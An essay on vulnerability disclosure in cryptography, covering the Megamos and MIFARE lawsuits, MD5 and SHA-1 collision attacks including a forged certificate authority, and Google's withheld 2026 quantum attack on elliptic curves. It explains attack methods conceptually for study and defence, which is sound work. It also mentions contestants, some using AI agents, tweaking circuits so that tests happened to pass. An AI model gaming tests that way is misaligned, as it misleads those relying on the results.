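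The quarrel might have been avoided if Volkswagen had heard about the flaw in November 2012. The researchers could have contacted car makers directly, since their paper lists 26 makes of vehicle that had used the chip, mostly taken from a locksmiths' guide published that year. Doing so might have brought the lawsuit forward and made a leak more likely. But the chip maker had little reason to pass on bad news to its customers, who needed it to choose a safer chip for their next models. Estonia, whose ID cards used Infineon chips, was in much the same position.

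The parties settled before a full trial. The researchers agreed to remove a single sentence describing part of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). They presented the paper in August 2015, two years late, and it described the cipher and all three attacks in detail. Removing that sentence hardly seems to justify a two-year delay.

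Carolina and Paterson had predicted that the injunction would make researchers avoid this kind of work, or avoid British colleagues. In *Above the Parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) studied researchers' experiences of legal risk and concluded that overly broad anti-hacking laws discourage good-faith work.

### Why a Dutch court had ruled the other way

Five years before the Volkswagen case, the same Radboud group, including Garcia and Verdult, had won a similar one over the MIFARE Classic. This contactless card, made by the Dutch company NXP, was used on public transport in the Netherlands and London and to open doors in offices and government buildings. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) reconstructed its secret cipher and described practical ways to attack it.

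Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says it notified NXP and the Dutch government in March 2008, sent NXP the paper in June and planned to publish in October. NXP objected that it needed more time. The university offered to let an arbitrator choose the publication date, but NXP did not accept (Computable) and asked a court in Arnhem to ban the paper.

On 18 July the court refused to ban publication. It held that free speech covers scientific publication and that a ban would require an "urgent and obvious threat to society" (UVA Security Research Group, *NXP Lawsuit*, 2008). It said that people needed to know about the card's weaknesses to protect themselves. It attributed any harm NXP suffered to the company's decision to make and sell a flawed chip, not to the article about it (Silicon Semiconductor). The court also found that the university had acted with due care.

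The length of the warning doesn't explain why the two courts disagreed, since the Megamos researchers gave EM nine months and NXP had only about seven. But NXP and the government were warned directly, whereas Volkswagen received no warning. The offer of arbitration may also have made the Radboud team look more careful than the Megamos researchers, who the English judge thought would publish regardless of objections.

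A more important difference was where the cipher came from. Karsten Nohl, who had worked on a separate attack on the MIFARE card, said the reverse engineering was legal and had needed no help from NXP (SecureIDNews' *Nohl* (2008)). The Megamos team had relied on another company's software, and the English claim for breach of confidence depended on that software's doubtful origins. If the team had paid a laboratory €50,000 to examine the chip, Volkswagen would have had a much weaker case.

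The courts also described the harm differently. The Arnhem court weighed free speech mainly against NXP's commercial interests (SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008)), although NXP had also warned of danger to its customers. Birss weighed free speech against the risk of car theft. He also applied a different test, based on who would probably win at trial.

Communications of the ACM doubted that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands. The company could sue in England because Garcia had taken a job at the University of Birmingham in February 2013, three months after the researchers reported the flaw to EM.

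## MD5 and SHA-1, attacks on hash functions in wide use

The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 had no single maker whom researchers could warn, unlike Infineon's chips and the Megamos Crypto chip. Ron Rivest published MD5 in the early 1990s, NIST published SHA-1 in 1995, and anyone could build either into a product. By the time researchers found practical attacks, web browsers, email encryption, software updates and credit card systems all relied on these functions. Nobody had a list of the users or could issue a patch to all of them.

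### Collisions, and the kind that forges certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value called its hash, which is 128 bits long for MD5 and 160 for SHA-1. People compare hashes to check that a file is intact. Digital signatures also depend on hashes, because the signer signs the hash rather than the whole document.

There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must have the same hash. Two such files are called a collision. If an attacker makes two contracts with the same hash and persuades someone to sign the first, the signature is also valid for the second. The attacker has to prepare both contracts, so a collision attack can't produce a second contract with the same hash as one that somebody else wrote. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^64 attempts for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

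Both functions read a file in blocks of 512 bits and update an internal state after each block. Once two files have led to the same state, adding the same ending to both keeps their hashes equal. In an ordinary collision, the two files also have the same beginning, P. The attacker computes two different pieces of random-looking data, C and C′, so that for any ending S

H(P ‖ C ‖ S) = H(P ‖ C′ ‖ S)

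where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker can choose two different beginnings:

H(P ‖ C ‖ S) = H(P′ ‖ C′ ‖ S)

This difference matters for web certificates. A certificate is a short file in which a company called a certification authority (CA) vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website. The website's name comes before the key, and the key can hide the random-looking data that a collision needs. An ordinary collision gives an attacker two certificates for the same name, which are of little use. With a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker can ask a CA to sign a certificate for their own website, then copy the signature onto a certificate in someone else's name.

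### Four years of warnings about MD5

Cryptographers found weaknesses in MD5 in 1993 and 1996, but it was still widely used in August 2004, when Wang, Feng and colleagues posted *Collisions for Hash Functions MD4, MD5, HAVAL-128 and RIPEMD* on the Cryptology ePrint Archive. The paper contained real MD5 collisions. A large IBM computer took about an hour to find the first half of a colliding pair and at most five minutes to find the second. The paper consists mostly of colliding data that anyone could check, and it barely explains the method. Wang's team delayed only that explanation, which Wang and Hongbo Yu published the following year.

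Later attacks came closer to forging real certificates. In 2005 Wang and two Dutch researchers made two certificates with the same MD5 hash and the same name but different keys. In 2007 Marc Stevens, then a master's student in Eindhoven, found a way to make chosen-prefix collisions, which allowed the names to differ too. Some certificate authorities kept signing with MD5, although every browser also accepted SHA-1.

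### A forged certification authority

In 2008 Sotirov, Stevens and five colleagues decided to try the attack on a real certificate authority (CA). They collected 30,000 certificates from CAs that the Firefox browser trusted (*MD5 considered harmful today*, 2008). About 9,000 of the certificates used MD5, and 97% of those came from RapidSSL, a brand owned by VeriSign.

To compute a collision, the team had to know in advance what the CA would write at the beginning of the certificate, including its serial number and the exact second it became valid. Both were easy to predict because RapidSSL issued each certificate six seconds after the buyer's final click and numbered its certificates in order. The team bought one on a Thursday to see the current number, guessed a number for Sunday night, and spent the weekend computing a collision on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. On Sunday it bought more certificates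 to bring the serial number up to the one it had guessed, then sent the request it had prepared. This worked on the fourth weekend, and the certificates cost $657 in total.

RapidSSL had signed a certificate for an ordinary website, and its signature was also valid for the team's forged certificate. The forged certificate described its holder as a CA, so the team could issue certificates for any website, and all common browsers would accept them. But as a precaution, the team had dated the forged certificate to August 2004, which made browsers reject it as expired. The date appeared before the colliding data in the certificate, so nobody could change it without invalidating the signature.

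The team warned the browser makers Microsoft and Mozilla only after both had signed a non-disclosure agreement. EFF negotiated the agreement, and Microsoft acted as go-between with the affected CAs, according to a mailing-list message from Sotirov (2008). VeriSign could fix the problem faster than anyone, but it heard only that it should stop using MD5. It complained that "we seem to be the only people not briefed on this".

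The researchers had avoided direct contact because they feared a company would ask a court to stop their talk in Berlin on 30 December. The cryptographer Steven Bellovin (2008) wrote in *Companies, Courts, and Computer Security* that this fear was reasonable. Volkswagen's injunction against the Megamos researchers five years later supports that view. Errata Security (2009) also defended the secrecy, arguing that a company willing to criticise the researchers after the talk might have tried to stop them before it.

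At the talk the team released both certificates so that anyone could check the collision. It withheld the forged CA's private key, its own software and its improvements to the 2007 method. It estimated that experts would need at least a month to repeat the work. Microsoft told customers that the announcement added little risk because the researchers had withheld these details (SC Magazine's *Hackers find hole to create rogue digital certificates*). By the next day VeriSign had stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL. The team published its method in March 2009 and its software in June, almost half a year after the main CAs had abandoned MD5. ROCA's discoverers also released their work in stages, but they published the method before Estonia had repaired its cards.

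Not warning VeriSign in advance did little harm, because it reacted within a day and an attacker would have needed a month to carry out the attack. But VeriSign's change only prevented new forgeries. The basic method had been public since May 2007, so someone could have secretly forged a CA certificate before the talk and kept using it afterward, because browsers still accepted MD5 signatures.

Flame, spyware discovered in the Middle East in 2012, used such an attack on a different target, the Windows update system. It infected computers through updates with a forged Microsoft signature, which its makers produced using their own secret chosen-prefix attack on MD5. Goodin (2017), in *At death’s door for years, widely used SHA1 function is now dead*, dates the forgery to around 2010. The forgery could only have worked if a signer that Windows trusted was still using MD5, well after Microsoft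 had helped warn other companies about MD5.

### SHAttered

SHA-1 lasted longer than MD5. In 2005 Wang and others described an attack that would take 2^69 operations, too many for anyone to carry out. Stevens (2013), in *New Collision Attacks on SHA-1*, reduced the estimate to 2^61 and put the program online. Anyone could then download an attack on a deployed hash function, but running it to the end took so much computation that the first known collision did not come for another four years.

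On 23 February 2017 Google and CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, announced that they had found a SHA-1 collision, and called the attack SHAttered. It was an ordinary collision, not a chosen-prefix one. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) puts the total at about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations. The first stage took around 6,500 years of processor time, and the second took about 100 years on graphics processors. Renting machines from Amazon for the second stage would have cost $560,000 at the normal price, or $110,000 for someone willing to wait for spare capacity. The team was lucky, because that stage should take about 2.5 times as much computing on average. Someone repeating it at the lower rate should expect to pay around $275,000.

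In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017), Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues immediately released two PDF files that looked different but had the same SHA-1 hash. They promised to wait 90 days before releasing code that would let anyone turn two images into a colliding pair of PDFs, in line with how Google treats flaws in products. Google also added a check for such files to Gmail and offered a free detector.

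The method for making PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash stayed secret for about three days. On the day the collision was announced, a commenter on Schneier on Security's *SHA-1 Collision Found* (2017) passed on an explanation from someone who had analyzed the published PDFs. By 26 February, people could download a script that made new colliding pairs (Slashdot's *Apache Subversion Fails SHA-1 Collision Test, Exploit Moves Into The Wild*).

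The script didn't have to repeat any of the lengthy computation. Each PDF contains a picture in the JPEG format, which allows comments that a viewer skips. The two files begin identically, and the first byte that differs is part of a comment's length, which is 383 bytes in one file and 371 in the other. A viewer therefore resumes reading at a different point in each file and displays a different picture. Everything after the colliding data is the same in both files, and by the equation for ordinary collisions it can be anything. The script can therefore make a new pair by keeping the beginning and replacing the two pictures.

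The 90-day delay therefore protected very little, because the published files revealed the part that Google had promised to hold back. The program for the large computation was much harder to reproduce, and CWI's catalogue dates its release to 2018 (Stevens, 2018, *GPU code for the first SHA-1 collision attack and two freestart attacks*). Publishing colliding data that didn't fit a common document format would have proved the same result and made forgery harder. The 2008 team had taken similar care by giving its forged certificate an expiry date that had already passed.

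### A broken repository

The PDFs did some damage without any new script. Within hours of the announcement, someone added both to the repository of WebKit, a browser engine, and corrupted it (PCWorld's *SHA 1 collision can break SVN code repositories* (2017)). WebKit used Subversion, a program that stores every version of a project's files. To save space, Subversion keeps only one copy of files with the same SHA-1 hash, so it stored one PDF and discarded the other. Whenever someone tried to fetch the discarded file, a second check, using MD5, found that the contents were wrong, and the fetch failed. Apache Subversion's advisory says versions 1.9.6 and 1.8.18 fixed the problem by rejecting colliding files. The project also offered scripts for people who could not upgrade immediately.

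Subversion had a maintainer and a simple patch, so it was a good case for coordinated disclosure. The SHAttered team seems not to have foreseen the problem. Its website, *We have broken SHA-1 in practice*, says that the flaw came to light in WebKit's repository and that the team confirmed it afterwards. Nobody could have tested every program that used SHA-1, but the paper named Git, Subversion's main rival, as an important user, and trying the two files on the leading version control systems would have taken an afternoon. Releasing a pair that didn't work as PDFs would not have prevented the failure, since any two files with the same hash caused it.

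Git was not vulnerable to the published pair, because it adds a short header to each file before hashing it. An attacker would have had to compute a new collision. That evening a Git developer, King (2017), posted a patch that added the collision detector to Git. Marc Stevens and Dan Shumow of Microsoft had written the detector, which can tell from a single file whether it belongs to a colliding pair. It works because the known attacks rely on particular patterns of differences between two files. Building this check into SHA-1 partly repaired the function without requiring anyone to migrate, because the modified version gives the usual hash for ordinary files and a different one for files that show signs of an attack.

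### The chosen-prefix attack of 2020

In January 2020, Leurent and Peyrin published the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They ran 900 graphics cards for two months, which cost $75,000. They thought that with cheaper rentals the same attack would cost $45,000 and an ordinary collision $11,000 (Schneier on Security's *New SHA-1 Attack*).

They used it against PGP, whose users vouch for one another by signing each other's keys. An attacker makes two keys with colliding data, one in their own name and one in the victim's. People who know the attacker sign the first key, and the attacker copies their signatures onto the second, which then seems to belong to the victim.

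This time Leurent and Peyrin warned the main software project in advance, telling GnuPG's developers about the result in October 2019. In November GnuPG released version 2.2.18, which ignores SHA-1 identity signatures made after 19 January 2019, so its users had a fix about six weeks before the attack became public. The researchers also contacted CAcert, a volunteer-run CA that signs PGP keys, and the developers of the OpenSSL encryption library.

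### Do demonstrations make people migrate?

Researchers often argue that a weakened primitive has no vendor to warn and no fix except migration, so only a public demonstration will get people to migrate. CWI and Google (2017) made this argument in a press release with the subheading "Industry deprecation proved to be too slow". The claim about vendors and fixes is too broad. MD5 and SHA-1 had no vendor, but VeriSign, Apache and GnuPG each had something they could fix, and GnuPG fixed it in private.

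The record on migration is mixed:

| Date | What researchers published | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | MD5 collisions | Six CAs still issued MD5 certificates in 2008 |
| December 2008 | A forged CA | RapidSSL dropped MD5 within a day, but Oracle was still telling Java developers to stop signing with it in 2017 |
| 2005 | A theoretical attack on SHA-1 | NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 |
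| 2015 | A low estimate of the cost of a SHA-1 collision | CAs and browser makers dropped a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016 |
| February 2017 | A SHA-1 collision | Firefox stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates the next day, but GnuPG still accepted new SHA-1 signatures on identities until late 2019 |

The 2004 collisions were a public demonstration too, but they did not persuade RapidSSL to stop using MD5. Bellovin allowed two years for changing a hash function, one to plan the change and one to carry it out, and RapidSSL took more than four. It switched when researchers produced a forged certificate with RapidSSL's signature. Companies seem more likely to act when shown that their own product is unsafe than when shown that the cryptography it relies on is broken.

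The demonstrations may have sped up the move away from MD5 and SHA-1 only slightly. VeriSign said it was already due to stop using MD5 in all its website certificates by the end of January 2009. Firefox had already planned to reject SHA-1 certificates in early 2017, and Chrome had started doing so that January. Browser makers had been pushing websites off SHA-1 for years, and they could set a deadline that everyone had to meet.

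In *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin broke only the inner part of SHA-1, and only from starting states they chose. From this they estimated in 2015 that a real collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 in rented computing. The estimate may have been more worthwhile than SHAttered, because it was enough to stop the proposal for more SHA-1 certificates and didn't give anyone a pair of files to misuse.

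Migration was slowest where nobody could set a deadline. The SHAttered team reported that up to 10% of credit card payment systems still used SHA-1 certificates in 2017. Git's users identify old releases by their SHA-1 hashes, so a new version of Git could not simply replace the hashes in millions of existing repositories. A demonstration showed these users that they had a problem but didn't make it easier to leave SHA-1. For Git, the collision detector was more immediately useful.

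## Google's 2026 attack on elliptic curves, proved but withheld

In March 2026 Google announced an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Unlike the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, which ran on hardware that anyone could buy or rent, it needs a larger quantum computer than anyone has yet built. Google published the computing resources the attack would need and a cryptographic proof that the method existed, but kept the method secret. A French researcher published a method that needs about the same resources 63 days later.

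### What a quantum computer would break

In Google's paper on the attack, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explain that elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, encrypted messages, software updates, passports and remote logins to servers. Most cryptocurrencies also depend on it, and they are unusually exposed because on most blockchains an owner can permanently lose coins to a single forged signature, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment.

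Bitcoin and Ethereum use a curve called secp256k1, whose equation is y² = x³ + 7, with arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime. A starting point P on the curve is public. A user picks a secret number k, adds k copies of P together, and publishes the result, Q = [k]P. Repeated doubling makes this quick even when k is enormous. Finding k from Q is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and no published method lets an ordinary computer solve it at this size. That may soon change. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned of discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and Wang's *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026) identifies the affected cryptography as elliptic curves.

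The quantum attack is an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. It uses the function

f(u, v) = [u]P + [v]Q

Since Q = [k]P, this equals [u + kv]P, so f keeps the same value whenever u falls by k and v rises by 1. The values of f therefore repeat in a pattern whose spacing is the secret number k. If k were 5, then f(12, 0), f(7, 1) and f(2, 2) would all be the same point, [12]P.

A quantum computer stores u and v in qubits, which can hold a combination of all possible values, and computes f on the whole combination. It then applies a Fourier transform to bring out repeating patterns, because measuring before this step would give only one random value. After the transform, a single measurement is enough to calculate k more than half the time.

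Nearly all of the attack's computation is adding points on the curve. Google's design handles 16 bits of u or v at a time, which takes 2 × 256 / 16 = 32 additions, and known shortcuts remove four of them. The attack therefore takes about 28 times as much computation as a single point addition, and Google's discovery was a more efficient way to do that addition.

### Half a million qubits and nine minutes

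Google states the attack's requirements in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory that engineers build from hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and the number of these gates largely determines how long the attack takes.

One version of Google's attack needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs fewer than 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and more than 2,200 qubits. Another earlier design needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

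Google estimates that either version would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a 20-fold reduction from the earlier figure of 9 million. Some of the reduction may come from the change of hardware, because the earlier figure was for a machine that computes with light, while Google assumed superconducting circuits like its own.

At 15 microseconds per gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. But the first half of the calculation doesn't depend on the victim's public key, so an attacker can do it in advance. When a payment reveals the key, the attacker needs only about nine more minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker could sometimes forge a competing payment in time.

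Existing quantum computers typically have hundreds of physical qubits, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026). On the day of Google's announcement, a team at Caltech published a design that would break a key in a few days using 26,000 atoms as qubits. Outside physicists told Quanta that the team's assumptions about speed were aggressive.

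### Why Google kept the circuits back

Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, found the more efficient point addition about a year before he wrote about it in June 2026. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls that he meant to publish it like his earlier work, but this time met objections. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will have a quantum computer able to break elliptic curve cryptography within a few years, but puts the chance above 10%. If it happens, some companies, especially hardware makers, may not have replaced their cryptography in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

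Google's paper makes a similar argument. The team had previously published complete attacks on RSA, but now feared giving hostile users a blueprint. It still wanted to publish the computing resources the attack needs, because people who overestimate them may put off replacing their cryptography. The paper compares withholding the attack to the longer embargoes that coordinated disclosure allows for hard-to-fix flaws, but its argument includes no date for publishing the circuits. There was also no vendor to write a patch, since every blockchain and website has to move to new schemes.

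The paper also describes a harm peculiar to cryptocurrency. A coin's value depends on public confidence as well as sound cryptography, so a frightening, unsupported estimate can do damage even if it is wrong. This is a reason to provide evidence for an estimate, but it doesn't justify withholding the circuits, because they would have been the best evidence. The proof was meant to make the estimate credible without revealing the circuits.

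Babbush and Neven write that Google "engaged with the U.S. government" before publishing, but they don't report what either side said. They urge other research teams to disclose their attacks in the same way.

### Proving a circuit exists without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers can check the proof but can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

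In Google's case the secret input was the circuit, and the program was a tester that anyone could read:

1. The program computes a hash of the circuit, which Google publishes. This commits Google to one particular circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random test inputs. Google can't pick easy tests, because any change to the circuit changes all of them.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops if an answer is wrong. An ordinary computer can do this because point addition is ordinary arithmetic, even when a quantum computer performs it.
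4. It counts the qubits and gates, and stops if either exceeds the published limit.
5. A tool called SP1 records each step of the run and compresses the record into a short proof that the program finished without stopping.

If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most

(1 − 0.01)^9024 ≈ 2^−130

Google could have kept making trivial changes to a bad circuit to get new tests, but it would have needed about 2^130 attempts to pass. A circuit that fails on only one input in a thousand would pass about once in 8,300 attempts, so a determined team could get it through.

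That hardly matters, because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that Google's paper is less explicit about how errors build up over 28 additions. If each addition had a 1% error rate, the total would be roughly 28%, and an attacker would need to run the attack 1.4 times on average, so the estimate would still be about right.

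The proof therefore shows that Google has a circuit for one point addition on secp256k1 that works on at least 99% of inputs and, in the version with fewer qubits, uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. A standard formula gives the qubits and gates needed for the full attack. It adds 16 qubits, and about 200,000 gates per addition, for looking up values in a table. The full attack uses 28 additions, which come to about 81 million gates, below the 90 million that Google announced.

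The proof doesn't cover the rest of Shor's algorithm, though other researchers have studied that part for years. It doesn't support the figures of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes either, since those depend on hardware that nobody has built at that scale. It also doesn't let other researchers improve the attack or search it for mistakes. The proof system uses elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge a proof.

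### A better proof with no real circuit

Nobody needed a quantum computer to forge one in April. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that passed Google's own check and seemed to beat both of its circuits:

| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
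| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

Ryan used two bugs in the testing program. Every operation in a circuit carries a number from 0 to 17 that gives its type. The program used this number to select which counter to increase, and then which operation to carry out. Google had left out the check that the number was valid, presumably to save computing time. With certain invalid numbers, the program carried out Toffoli gates without counting them. The forged circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates.

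The second bug let Ryan erase qubits. A Toffoli gate replaces qubit c with c ⊕ (a AND b), and the program never checked that a, b and c were different. If all three are the same qubit, the result is a ⊕ (a AND a) = 0. No quantum computer could run a circuit that does this, because every quantum gate must be reversible. Designers of real circuits spend much of their effort clearing away intermediate results reversibly, and the bug let Ryan skip that work.

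Even so, the first complete forgery used 1,288 qubits, 113 more than Google's smaller circuit. Ryan got below 1,175 by adapting a space-saving method that two researchers had published in 2003.

Google fixed the program and issued new proofs for the same circuits, and Babbush and colleagues revised their paper on 15 April. The forgery gave no reason to doubt Google's circuits, which passed the corrected test. But for about two weeks, anyone who found the same bugs could have announced a fake breakthrough with a valid proof, raising the kind of false alarm about cryptocurrencies that Google feared.

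Trail of Bits concludes that a zero-knowledge proof does not remove the need for trust. Readers no longer have to trust the quantum physicists, but they still have to trust the people who wrote the testing program and the proof system. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions. A company that also kept its testing program secret would be asking readers for much more trust.

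### The secret lasts 63 days

In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) described two complete circuits and released the code to build and test them. The Cryptology ePrint Archive received the paper on 1 June, 63 days after Google's.

The most demanding step in adding two points is a division modulo the prime. Designers usually do this with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly halves, swaps and subtracts one pair of numbers while updating a second pair that eventually holds the answer. This takes a lot of memory on a quantum computer, which can't simply discard its intermediate results and so has to keep both pairs and a history of the steps.

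Schrottenloher's circuit first runs Euclid's algorithm on the first pair alone and records its choices as a string of bits. This pair always ends at the same known values, so its qubits become free. The circuit then replays the recorded choices on the second pair. This performs the division directly, without computing an inverse and multiplying by it. The record takes about 2.12 qubits for each bit of the prime, and the second pair takes two more per bit. That comes to about 1,055 qubits for a 256-bit prime, though the finished circuits use somewhat more.

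Google's own researchers came up with the idea of recording and replaying, and published it in October 2025 in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, which also depends on multiplication. Gidney admits that the team knew all along that anyone could work out the circuits from its earlier papers. Trail of Bits had also come close in April, when it identified the division as where Google must have saved qubits.

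The table compares the circuits with later ones from a public contest called ECDSA.Fail. Only the last row includes the table lookups needed for a full attack.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates per addition |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
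| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Schrottenloher knew why Google kept its attack secret but chose to follow the field's earlier practice of making results fully reproducible, and declined to discuss the wider argument in a technical paper.

### Gidney changes his mind

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and gave three reasons why proofs like Google's are a poor way to keep a secret. First, announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Second, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. Third, criminals and governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney had expected the secret to come out within the year, and now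 thinks that such proofs have negligible benefits and that "we should just publish openly."

In the week of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had also written in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that other groups might soon find the circuit now that they knew it existed. A commenter on the post recalled how quickly outsiders had rebuilt the ROCA attack.

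Schrottenloher's paper is only weak evidence that the announcement revealed the secret. He had already co-written the design that used only 1,100 qubits, and Google's 2025 paper was in print, so he might have found the better circuit without the announcement. But he learned from it how far the required resources could fall, and his circuits were very close to Google's figures.

The ECDSA.Fail contest is stronger evidence, because Gidney says its organisers created it as a direct result of Google's paper. More than a hundred people and their AI agents competed to build the most efficient point addition, and each accepted improvement was published for others to build on. Long, Pender and colleagues report in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) that by 26 July the contestants had halved Google's figure for qubits multiplied by gates. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both papers, and Gidney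 reviewed a draft of *ECDSA.Fail*.

The contest's scores overstate the progress a little. The contest set an easier task, in which one of the two points is known in advance. Its test was also much like Google's, and contestants sometimes altered irrelevant details of a circuit until the resulting test inputs happened to suit it. Long and colleagues therefore built the adapted version in the table, which gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. This version still needs fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's circuits, though the teams' counting methods differ slightly and nobody has yet assembled a full attack from it.

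Other teams also kept publishing, despite Google's call for restraint. In July, Han Luo and colleagues cut the full attack to 835 qubits, using about two billion gates, in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026). By October, according to Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026), someone had built an open circuit with 893 qubits that stayed within Google's published gate limit. That month, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) reported that language models had found a new design for modular inversion, the central operation in the division step. The quantum computing company IonQ published what it called a complete blueprint for an attack with 20,000 qubits.

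Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says that Google's secrecy "backfired". A more efficient attack than the one Google had hidden did become public. But full publication might have set off the same race to improve the attack, from a better starting point. The secrecy clearly failed, but it is harder to show that it left anyone worse off.

### Was it reasonable to try?

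The best argument for Google's choice is that defenders needed to know what resources the attack would require but didn't need the circuits. The remedy is to move to quantum-resistant schemes, whichever circuit an attacker would use. With KRACK, by contrast, vendors had to understand the flaw to repair it. Symbolic Software criticised Google for asking people to rely on a result they couldn't fully examine, but even without the circuits it advised all its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography.

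Withholding was also easier to reverse, since Google could publish the circuits later if secrecy proved pointless but could not take them back once published. Some potential victims can't protect themselves however much notice they get. About 1.7 million bitcoins are held in an old format that exposes their public keys, and many of their owners have probably died or lost their private keys. If keeping the circuits secret delayed the first thefts by even a year, there would be another year to decide what to do with those coins.

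Aaronson was at first drawn to this view. Google's proof reminded him of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the answer. But the security experts he most respects told him that decades of experience supported publishing. They said that if publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, perhaps that needed to happen.

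Secrecy could stop a theft only if it lasted until someone had a quantum computer to run the circuit on. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* sets a 2029 target for moving the company to quantum-resistant cryptography. The 63 days were about 6% of the time from the announcement to the start of 2029, and just under 5% of the time to the end of that year. They were about 2% of the time to the US government's target of 2035.

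Even 5% is generous, because no machine could have run the circuits during those 63 days. Any organisation able to build a computer with half a million qubits could also hire researchers to study Google's earlier papers. A secret based on an entirely new idea might have lasted longer, but Google had already published the main idea behind this one. Gidney's team knew this, so withholding the circuits makes more sense as an experiment with a new kind of disclosure than as a way to protect anyone's coins.

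The experiment had a modest drawback, which was that until June people planning their defences had to rely on an estimate that only Google could examine in full. Ivezic argues in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that Schrottenloher's circuits gave them an estimate they could check themselves and left hardware as the main uncertainty.

Zero-knowledge proofs might work better with short embargoes. Trail of Bits says such proofs can show why a patch matters but can't replace publishing the details later. With today's tools, the researchers who forged a certification authority in 2008 could have proved to VeriSign that they held a certificate bearing RapidSSL's signature without showing how they had made it. VeriSign would have had good reason to stop using MD5 before the talk, and the researchers would have needed to keep their method secret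 for only a few days.

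## AI-found weaknesses of late 2026, some published and some withheld

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics due to replace elliptic curves in cryptography. Anyone can check that result. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, but said they would not publish the methods. Only a small group of people has seen those findings.

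### A faster attack on lattices too large to use

Anthropic released four papers with machine-checked proofs. One describes the attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice cryptography. The attack matters because of ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Both are NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers.

Like HAWK, these schemes build their lattices from polynomials to keep keys small. Each polynomial has n coefficients, and a number k, called the rank, determines how many polynomials a key contains. The most practical earlier attacks ignore this structure and treat the lattice like any other, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. Anthropic's attack exploits it. For a fixed k, the running time is roughly

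n^(c·log n) = 2^(c·(log n)²)

where c is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The running time of the earlier attacks grows exponentially with n, so the new attack must overtake them if n is large enough.

An invented example shows how this can be a major discovery and still be harmless today. Suppose an older attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and the new one has c = 16:

| n | Older attack | New attack |
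|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^2704 |

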